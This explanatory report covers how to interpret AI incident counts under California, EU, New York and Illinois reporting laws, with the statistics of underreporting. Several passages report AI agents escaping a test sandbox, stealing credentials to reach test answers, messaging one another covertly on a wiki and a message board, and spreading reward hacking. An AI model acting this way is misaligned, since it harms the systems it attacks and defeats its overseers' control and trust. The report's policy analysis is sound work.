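# Interpreting Counts of AI Safety Incidents Reported Under Mandatory Reporting Laws

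## Which laws require AI incident reports and what numbers exist so far

AI incident reporting laws require companies that develop AI to notify a public authority of certain serious events involving their systems. Airlines and drug makers have had similar duties for decades, but these duties are new for developers of the most capable AI models. Laws covering these developers are already in force in California and the European Union, and others take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027.

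California's first annual report on the incidents reported to it is due that same day. If the total is zero, perhaps nothing serious happened in 2026, but companies may also have missed incidents, noticed them and not reported them, or correctly concluded that the law did not cover them. A total of five would be just as hard to interpret, since the reports could come from five dangerous products or from one unusually careful company. Interpreting either number starts with knowing who had to report, to which office, and over what period.

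### California

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires "frontier developers" to report incidents. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards that figure.

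The threshold is high enough to exclude some well-known companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places both Mistral AI of France and Cohere of Canada below it, based on estimates of their computing use. California encourages but does not require reports about models below the threshold.

A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident", which mostly means an event involving death, injury or catastrophic damage, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which may be the police rather than Cal OES. The statute makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour rule but does not specify whether a company that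 has alerted the police must also report to Cal OES, so the state's count may omit some of the most urgent incidents.

The law requires frontier developers of any revenue to report incidents, although news accounts often tie it to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as the broadcaster CNA did in a September 2026 explainer. That threshold defines "large frontier developers", who must also publish their safety frameworks. Only they can be fined for failing to report, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fine.

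California's count could also fall without any drop in incidents. Cal OES may designate a federal rule that is at least as strict as California's, and a developer may then comply by following the federal rule instead. The federal rule need not require reports to California, so if Cal OES ever designates one, incidents reported under it could be missing from the state's total.

### The European Union

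The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One, in Article 55, applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most advanced models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. These providers must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for enforcing these rules, and where appropriate to national authorities.

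The Act requires this "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more precise. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists its deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The provider then updates its report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final version within 60 days after that.

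Article 55 has applied since August 2025. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking it until August 2026, and the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A rise in reports after that date could reflect the threat of fines as easily as a rise in incidents.

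The same article raises a doubt about coverage of unreleased models, because Article 55's duties apply once a provider places a model on the market. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. California's law applies whether or not a model has been released, because it defines a frontier model by its training alone. Cal OES's reporting form must also ask whether an incident involved internal use.

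Article 73 covers different companies, the providers of "high-risk" AI systems. These are systems for sensitive uses that the Act lists, whatever the size of the model inside them. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 73* gives providers at most 15 days to report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement of EU law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. National authorities must pass each report on to the Commission immediately. Fines for breaches involving high-risk systems can reach €15 million, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026).

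The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, and many copies of the text still show that date. The EU has since amended the Act's timetable, and ABC Color describes a phase-in that lasts until 2028. If a national authority reports zero incidents, the amended text can show whether companies had to report during the period covered.

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on the reporting duty by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 26 September. It took comments until 7 November (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). The final guidance may define reportable incidents differently from the draft, so companies that report early may apply a different standard from those that report later.

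### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the two laws' definition of a reportable incident as essentially the same as California's. The main difference is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California.

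In Illinois, a developer reports to two bodies, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and the state's Attorney General. California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. In Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A company still investigating a suspicious event could therefore have to report to Illinois before it has to report to California. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

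| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Cal OES | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
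| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or critical infrastructure | Originally 2 August 2026; timetable since amended |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | State authorities | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2027 |

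### Where no general duty exists

The United States has no federal law that generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behavior by their systems. CNA's explainer lists the older rules that can apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident matters to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads customers about safety. None of these rules covers a company that discovers alarming behavior in testing if no data is lost and no investor or customer is harmed. Members of Congress have introduced bills to close that gap.

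Binding reporting duties are rare elsewhere. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. A year later, Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but neither the United States nor China. Only 22% of the provisions they found on general-purpose AI were in binding law. Where these jurisdictions require incident reports, companies mostly file them through channels built for other purposes, and the duty tends to fall on companies that use AI rather than those that build the models. For example, an AI failure at a bank may be reported to the banking regulator but never counted as an AI incident.

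### Filings, public disclosures and published totals

Filings, public disclosures and published totals are easy to confuse in news coverage of AI incidents. A filing is a report that a developer submits to an authority. A public disclosure is an account anyone can read, whether from the company, outside researchers or a newspaper. A published total is the number an authority releases after reviewing the filings. An event can lead to any one of these without the other two.

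In a case from Germany, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a collaborative website for German-speaking developers, to post messages to one another between 11 May and 2 July 2026. Four security researchers discovered this and counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September. Two days later, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI had sent an incident report, but would not say when. The public therefore learned of the episode from outsiders and cannot tell whether OpenAI filed its report before or after they exposed it.

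Independent researchers reported in September 2026 that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had submitted no formal report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws.

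Authorities also learn of incidents by routes that produce no filing, so they may know of considerably more incidents than their counts of filings show. When OpenAI and Anthropic revealed hacking by their models in July 2026, Commission officials said that both companies had briefed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Such a briefing may not lead to a formal report. By 1 September the Commission had also sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, and the answers to these are not incident reports either. Fischer and Presta note that in Australia, OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then notified the government through a general public inbox.

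Even in a complete set, the number of filings may not match the number of incidents. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a provider may group several similar incidents in one report, which lowers the number of filings. Updates and final reports raise it, because a single incident can generate several documents. California likewise lets a developer amend its first report. An authority that counts documents will get a different total from one that counts incidents, so readers need to know which was counted.

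California's law calls for Cal OES to report "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed since its previous report. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may also review reports from the public, so its total could include incidents that no company reported. An incident that a developer discovers in late December may not reach Cal OES until January and would then count in the following year's report.

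### Official totals as of December 2026

As of early December 2026, no authority is known to have published a total under these laws. California's tracker of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027 and showed nothing filed in August 2026. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page where companies submit reports, gives no figures. From the same date, the Attorney General must produce a separate annual report on warnings from employees of AI companies. California may therefore release two numbers at about the same time, but only the Cal OES number counts critical safety incidents. Illinois will also require annual reports from its emergency management agency, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, but companies there have no duty to file before 2027.

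The Commission has confirmed individual filings without giving a total, and press accounts disagree even about a single company. Fischer and Presta say that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, and so does Euractiv. Euractiv and the news agencies disagree about the German website. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* says the Commission confirmed a report on 7 September, but Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported that incident. Regnier, as quoted by ABC Color, confirmed "an incident report" from OpenAI without naming the event, which may have started the confusion. Someone counting OpenAI's known filings from the press would get one or two, depending on which account they trusted.

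From January 2027, a single event could require filings in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. Adding the four totals would then count it four times.

Unofficial counts are much larger than any California is likely to publish. Schwab and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported cases and recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They also cite the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, which recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by AI agents against real systems or people in ten test runs. Neither source uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. According to Fischer and Presta, no case of an AI agent breaking out of its test environment, including the Hugging Face attack, had clearly met that definition by the end of November 2026. California could therefore accurately report zero critical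 safety incidents for a year in which such breakouts repeatedly made the news.

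## The arithmetic linking real events to reported incidents

The number of incident reports that reach an authority depends on five quantities, and only one of them measures how dangerous AI systems are in use.

Exposure is the amount of AI activity in which something could go wrong. Analysts might count it in users, agent runs or hours of use. The rate is the number of serious events per unit of exposure, such as a million agent runs. Exposure times rate gives the number of serious events, whether or not anyone notices them. If a company doubles its users and its product becomes no more dangerous, it can still expect twice as many serious events.

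Three shares then shrink that number. Only some serious events meet the legal definition of a reportable incident. Developers detect some of those, and they file reports on some of the ones they detect. As a formula:

expected filings = E × r × q × d × f

E is exposure, r is the rate of serious events, and q is the share of those events that meet the legal definition of a reportable incident. Developers detect a share d of reportable incidents and file reports on a share f of those they detect. Completeness is d × f, the share of reportable incidents that developers both detect and file. If they detect half and file reports on 80% of those, completeness is 0.4, and the authority never receives reports on the other 60% of reportable incidents.

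"Expected" means the average over many hypothetical years with the same conditions. The count in any real year will be somewhat higher or lower by chance. The formula leaves out reports that the law did not require, which raise the count. For example, a cautious company might report an event that turns out to fall outside the definition.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser version with three factors: exposure, how often harm occurs per unit of exposure, and how readily people notice and report incidents. Splitting the last factor helps when analyzing mandatory reporting, because different things change each part. Legislators can change q by redrafting a definition, better monitoring raises d, and the threat of fines may raise f.

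Epidemiologists make a similar distinction. Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, separate infected people who never see a doctor from patients who do but whose cases never reach the health authorities. In their worked example, 90% of infections cause symptoms, 60% of people with symptoms seek care, and the notification system captures 55% of those. Working backwards from 1,000 recorded cases gives about 1,800 patients, 3,000 people with symptoms and 3,300 infections. Anyone who knew the corresponding shares for AI incidents could apply the same calculation to a count of filings.

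### Why one total fits many situations

In the following invented example, 5% of serious events meet the legal definition (q = 0.05) and developers report 80% of the reportable incidents they detect (f = 0.8). Only the number of serious events and the share detected differ between rows.

| Serious events (E × r) | Reportable incidents | Share detected (d) | Completeness (d × f) | Expected filings |
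|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 4 |

An authority would expect four filings in every case, although the bottom row has four times as many serious events as the top one. The 400 events could come from 10 million agent runs with 40 serious events per million, or from systems that are half as dangerous per run but used twice as much, with 20 million runs and 20 serious events per million.

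A single total gives one equation with five unknowns, so a reader can work out any one factor only by knowing the other four. More totals do not solve this by themselves. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) explains why, using tuberculosis in Brazil. If true cases occur at some average rate and each has the same chance of being recorded, the recorded counts depend only on the rate multiplied by that chance. A high rate with poor recording can therefore fit the data exactly as well as a low rate with good recording. Ten years of counts under unchanged conditions would give a more precise estimate of the product, but would not separate the rate from the chance of recording.

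Trying to avoid assumptions does not produce a usable estimate either. If an analyst treats every reporting share from 0 to 1 as equally likely and uses a standard "uninformative" starting assumption about the number of events, the estimated average number of true events is infinite. This happens because very low reporting shares remain possible, and each implies an enormous number of hidden events. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) describes this result, which Moreno and Girón published in 1998.

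Separating the factors therefore requires information from outside the count. Stoner and colleagues write that this can be either a subset of records known to be complete or independent knowledge of the share of events that get reported. Bradshaw and Blei used a national survey that asks people about crimes, including those they never reported. For AI, even exposure is hard to establish. Mengesha and colleagues found that data on deployment and use is missing or unpublished for most types of harm.

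Four filings do establish a minimum. If each describes a different event that meets the definition, at least four reportable incidents occurred.

### What a count of zero can rule out

A year may pass with no filings by chance. Under a Poisson model, which assumes that events happen independently and at a steady average rate, the chance of receiving no filings is e^−μ, where μ is the expected number. That chance is 37% when μ is 1, 14% when it is 2, and 5% when it is 3.

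A count of zero filings is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an expected count of up to about 3, because a higher expected count would produce zero filings less than 5% of the time. *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* gives this limit as 3.00, or 3.69 under a stricter convention that allows only a 2.5% chance of zero filings.

Doctors call this arithmetic the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons whose colleagues were claiming operations with no deaths or complications. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, where n is more than 30, its true risk could still be as high as 3/n. After 100 operations without the complication, a surgeon can rule out a risk much above 3%, but not a risk of 2%.

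At full completeness, the limit of 3 filings is also a limit of 3 reportable incidents. At lower completeness, the limit on incidents is 3 divided by completeness, or about 15 when completeness is 0.2. The table below lists this limit at different levels of completeness, along with the range that fits a count of four filings. That range is 1.09 to 10.24 at full completeness, according to the reference table, and the other rows divide those figures by completeness.

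| Completeness | Expected reportable incidents compatible with no filings | Expected reportable incidents compatible with four filings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 3 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 0.8 | up to 3.7 | 1.4 to 12.8 |
| 0.4 | up to 7.5 | 2.7 to 25.6 |
| 0.2 | up to 15 | 5.5 to 51.2 |
| 0.05 | up to 60 | 21.8 to 204.8 |

At a completeness of 0.2, a year with no filings could have had more reportable incidents than a year with four filings. The upper limit on the number of incidents grows without bound as completeness approaches zero, so an authority that knows nothing about completeness cannot rule out any number of incidents, however large.

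*Missing data as data* gives the example of a burglary survey. If 99% of a city's residents respond and none reports a burglary, burglaries are probably rare, assuming the residents are truthful. If only 10% respond, the absence of reported burglaries is much weaker evidence. A survey at least shows who responded. But under a law that requires reports only when something happens, a company that searched its records and found nothing and a company that never searched both file nothing.

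Campus crime figures show that uninformative zeros can be common even when the law requires publication. US colleges must publish the number of sexual assaults reported to them each year. Bradshaw and Blei examined 1,973 institutions from 2014 to 2019 and found that 42% of the annual figures were zero, and that 22% of the institutions had zeros in every year. Some zeros came from schools with as many as 36,000 students. Bradshaw and Blei used a typical rate, based on the national survey, of about 4 assaults per 1,000 people a year, which would mean roughly 150 a year at a school of that size. Some of those would happen away from campus, but a true total of zero is very unlikely.

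The limits of 3 and 15 apply only to events that meet the legal definition. If 5% of serious events were reportable, 15 reportable incidents would correspond to 300 serious events. If q were close to zero, there could be thousands. None of the agent breakouts of 2026 clearly met California's definition, so they could have been missing from the state's count even if every reportable incident had been detected and reported.

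The upper limit is also easy to misuse as a forecast. If an official budgets for 15 incidents because zero filings cannot exclude that many, the budget covers the top of the plausible range. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution may backfire when people use the limit in further calculations. The paper recommends openly stating what is already known about the risk, combining it with the zero, and using the whole range of results. For AI incidents, that knowledge would include breakouts that companies and researchers have made public.

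### When incidents are not independent

The limits above assume that incidents occur independently and at a steady average rate. AI developers release new models several times a year, so the rate is unlikely to hold steady. A model released late in the year might account for only a tenth of a company's exposure that year. If the company files no reports, the limit on that model's rate of reportable incidents is then ten times the limit for all the company's models together. Readers could easily take a year without filings as reassurance about the newest model, even though there is less evidence about that model than about the others.

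Incidents may also set off other incidents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbors. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But no agent in the networks cheated on a second problem, and in a separate experiment one of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied a cheat.

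Cheating on a coding test is far below any legal reporting threshold. But if more serious misbehavior spreads in a similar way, reportable incidents will come in batches, and zero filings will rule out much less. For example, if incidents always came in batches of ten and every incident were reported, zero filings would be consistent with up to 3 expected batches, or 30 expected incidents instead of 3.

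With completeness at 0.2, the limit depends on how developers miss incidents. It is about 34 if they miss each one independently, because at least one incident from most batches will still reach the authority. It is 150 if they catch or miss each batch as a whole, as might happen when one company's monitoring has a blind spot.

Incidents can cluster because they share a cause, even if none of them triggers another. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. According to Anthropic, one outside partner built all the tests, and in each a configuration error had left internet access open. The company counts four incidents, but they involved seven test runs, four of which attacked the same target.

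If the four incidents are treated as independent events, they are consistent with an expected number between about 1 and 10. If they are counted as a single event because the open internet connection caused them all, the range for the expected number of such failures is 0.03 to 5.57. Four incidents with one cause are much weaker evidence about how often such failures happen than four incidents with separate causes.

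The five factors can also change together. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within a day. The two affected organizations it reached had noticed nothing. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records the first search had missed.

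OpenAI's disclosure sharply raised the share of incidents that Anthropic detected, but it could not have caused those incidents, because they had already happened. If these incidents had been reportable in California, where the deadline runs from discovery, the filings would have clustered in the summer for events going back to January.

Public alarm can raise detection and filing at the same time. Gibbons and colleagues expect that during disease outbreaks, more sick people will seek care and more doctors will test for the disease and report it. In an invented AI case with 20 reportable incidents, a frightening event doubles detection from 0.25 to 0.5 and filing from 0.4 to 0.8. Expected filings rise from two to eight with no change in the number of incidents. An analyst who corrected only for better detection would conclude that incidents had doubled.

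Sometimes publicity changes how much harm occurs. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* tracked side-effect reports in New Zealand after patients switched to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Reports averaged 6 a month before any news coverage and about 79 a month over the four months when television covered the story. The nocebo effect, in which expecting a side effect brings on symptoms, may explain part of the rise. The coverage may have made more patients feel ill, as well as leading more of them to notice and report symptoms. Something similar could happen with AI if coverage of a successful attack leads other people to try it.

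Completeness may also be lowest where incidents are most common, since a company with weak controls could have both more incidents and poorer monitoring. Suppose one company has 10 reportable incidents and a completeness of 0.9, while another has 90 and a completeness of 0.1. Each would be expected to file nine reports. An authority that divided the 18 reports by the companies' average completeness, 0.5, would estimate 36 incidents, when the true number was 100.

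## Which events the legal definitions count

The legal definition of a reportable incident determines q, the share of serious events that can be counted. In California, developers usually have to report an event only if it kills or injures someone or causes a catastrophe. The EU's definition covers more kinds of harm and less severe harm, but it also generally requires that the harm has already happened. Some of the best-known AI incidents of 2026 caused great alarm but little measurable damage, and lawyers disagree about whether companies had to report them.

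### California's critical safety incidents

California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. An event needs to fit only one of them to qualify.

| Category | Event | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | A "catastrophic risk" materializes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
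| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the behavior must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

Theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, is a critical safety incident only if it leads to an injury or death. This is true even if a foreign government steals the weights of the world's most capable model, although anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Loss of control, which the statute does not define, also counts only if it leads to an injury or death. In both categories, one injured person is enough, and the injury need not be serious.

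The catastrophe category has much stricter requirements. A single incident must cause harm that exceeds the figures in the table. The statute also requires that the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

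The statute's definition would therefore not cover an autonomous cyberattack that caused $900 million in damage and injured nobody. It also appears not to cover a $2 billion attack in which criminals directed the model at every step, because the model would have been under human oversight. The statute also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere, from lawful federal activity, and from software combinations in which the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

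Harm from ordinary use mostly falls outside the definition too. Suppose a user dies after following a chatbot's wrong medical advice. Nobody stole the model's weights, the developer did not lose control of the model in any usual sense, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

Only the deception category can cover an event that harmed nobody. The model must deceive its developer, so lying to a customer does not count. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to elicit it, so researchers do not have to report experiments in which they deliberately provoke it. The company must then judge whether the episode demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and two careful companies could easily disagree.

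### The same definition in New York and Illinois

The amended version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's four categories almost word for word. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that Illinois defines the term identically.

New York's legislature first passed a broader definition in 2025. It covered incidents such as breaches by outsiders and alarming behavior by the models, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, lawmakers already planned to rewrite much of it to match California's language, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), nine months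 before the law was due to take effect.

New York and California could still publish different totals for the same year. In New York, as in Illinois, the 72 hours to report can start once a developer has reason to believe an incident occurred, so some New York filings may describe events that turn out not to qualify. New York's law also covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited colleges doing academic research.

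A developer can comply with New York's law by following an approved federal rule instead, but it must then send the state a copy of each federal incident report, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). California does not require this. The reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which will publish its first annual summary in 2028. The law also excludes a fall in the value of a company's shares from property damage. Without that exclusion, a one-day fall in share price could push an incident's damage past $1 billion.

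### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of the following, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
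- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough to meet the definition, and the Act sets no minimum amount of damage in euros. It also doesn't limit the definition to particular kinds of model behavior. A breach of fundamental rights can count without physical harm, so a recruitment system that illegally rejected women could qualify.

The word "indirectly" extends the definition to cases where a person or another system acts on the AI's output. Infor.pl's *Nie każdy błąd AI można naprawić. Przepisy przewidują poważne incydenty i procedury*, a Polish legal guide, explains that the serious consequences may result only from a later decision. For example, a hospital's AI system might wrongly rate a patient as low-risk, and a doctor might rely on that rating and discharge the patient, who then dies. To establish the link between the output and the harm, the company may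 have to reconstruct what data the system received, who saw its output and what they did with it.

Under Article 73, which covers high-risk systems, the reporting deadline starts once the provider establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The provider can submit an incomplete report and finish it later. California would probably not count the death after a chatbot's medical advice, but that death could meet the EU's definition if the advice contributed to it.

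Other parts of the definition are narrower than they look. Read literally, "irreversible" would exclude a blackout that engineers later fixed, unless it also caused one of the other harms. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 would count only significant, large-scale infringements of fundamental rights. Taylor Wessing reports that, for property, the draft considers how significant the damaged property is and whether the damage is permanent. For the environment, the draft refers to EU directives that presume irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems.

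DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined and that industry has criticized it for this. Two companies may therefore report different totals because their lawyers classify similar events differently.

Few filings under Article 73 are likely soon. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

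The Code of Practice, which applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, sets a reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which are not among the harms in Article 3(49) of the Act. It also covers near misses, which the Act never mentions. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that near misses appear in three of the Code's measures. They can require a company to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model, and the company also considers them when it looks for new risks. But the Code's reporting commitment covers only serious incidents, so a company can record many near misses without adding to the AI Office's count.

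### How the laws apply to the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, and on a more powerful unreleased one. OpenAI had turned off the safety filters it uses in its products and had tried to keep the agents off the internet. They got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they had inferred that it held the test answers. Over a weekend they collected passwords and access keys and spread through several of Hugging Face's internal systems, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026).

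Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company had gone to the police before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI said it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face disclosed it, and acknowledged its agents' role on 21 July. Booth describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited. Observers called the breach the first real case of an AI system escaping its developer's control.

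California did not count the attack, which the state said fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The state's Attorney General still sued OpenAI in November over its testing practices (L.A. Times, 2026, *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*).

The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which closely matched the statute's description of a catastrophic risk. But nobody died or was injured, and no published estimate puts the damage near $1 billion, so the incident could count only under the deception category.

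In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that it was uncertain whether the attack met each condition of the deception category. The agents tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which could count as deceiving OpenAI, but it was not publicly known whether they had tried to hide this. The attack happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exclusion for tests arguably did not apply. The hardest condition to meet was materially increased catastrophic risk, because the attack showed strong hacking ability but fell far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss.

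The same attack in 2027 would raise the same doubts in New York and Illinois.

#### What OpenAI filed in the EU

OpenAI told the European Commission about the attack before it told the public. An official said the Commission would see whether to follow up more formally, according to the Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, which cites Reuters. If OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, it informed the Commission within about five days.

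The only OpenAI filing the Commission has confirmed concerned the German wiki, according to The Next Web, although some press accounts call this briefing a report. The Commission did not say which article of the Act OpenAI used for that filing.

OpenAI may not have had to file that report. Hennis finds it hard to fit the wiki episode into Article 3(49), because nobody died, infrastructure kept running, and agents' messages on a dormant website are far from serious harm to property. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier to file in doubtful cases. If Hennis is right, the one OpenAI filing that the Commission has confirmed describes an event that was not reportable, and an event with a stronger case for being reportable may have led only to a briefing.

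#### Whether the AI Act required a report

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The attack involved both a released model and an unreleased one, which suggests how both conclusions could be true. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe (DIGITAL SME, *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*), so Article 55 applied to it. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that Article 55 did not apply, even if the damage had been identical.

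The type of harm is also debatable. The attack did not kill anyone, so a report would probably have to cite serious harm to property or, if the agents reached personal data, a breach of data protection obligations. An escape that did less damage might meet neither condition.

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption excludes such testing altogether. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. That argument is stronger for the unreleased model than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the same article, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents did reach the real world, but OpenAI could argue that it never meant to test them there.

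Data protection law imposes its own duty to report. HSF Kramer's lawyers write that a personal data breach is reportable under UK and EU law even if no human carried out the attack. A data protection authority could therefore receive a report of an AI incident that is missing from every count of AI incidents.

### One incident or seven hundred

In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. A government could record this as one incident or as hundreds.

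| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Organizations attacked in this intrusion | 1 |
| OpenAI models involved | 2 |
| Agents that joined the attack | about 700 |
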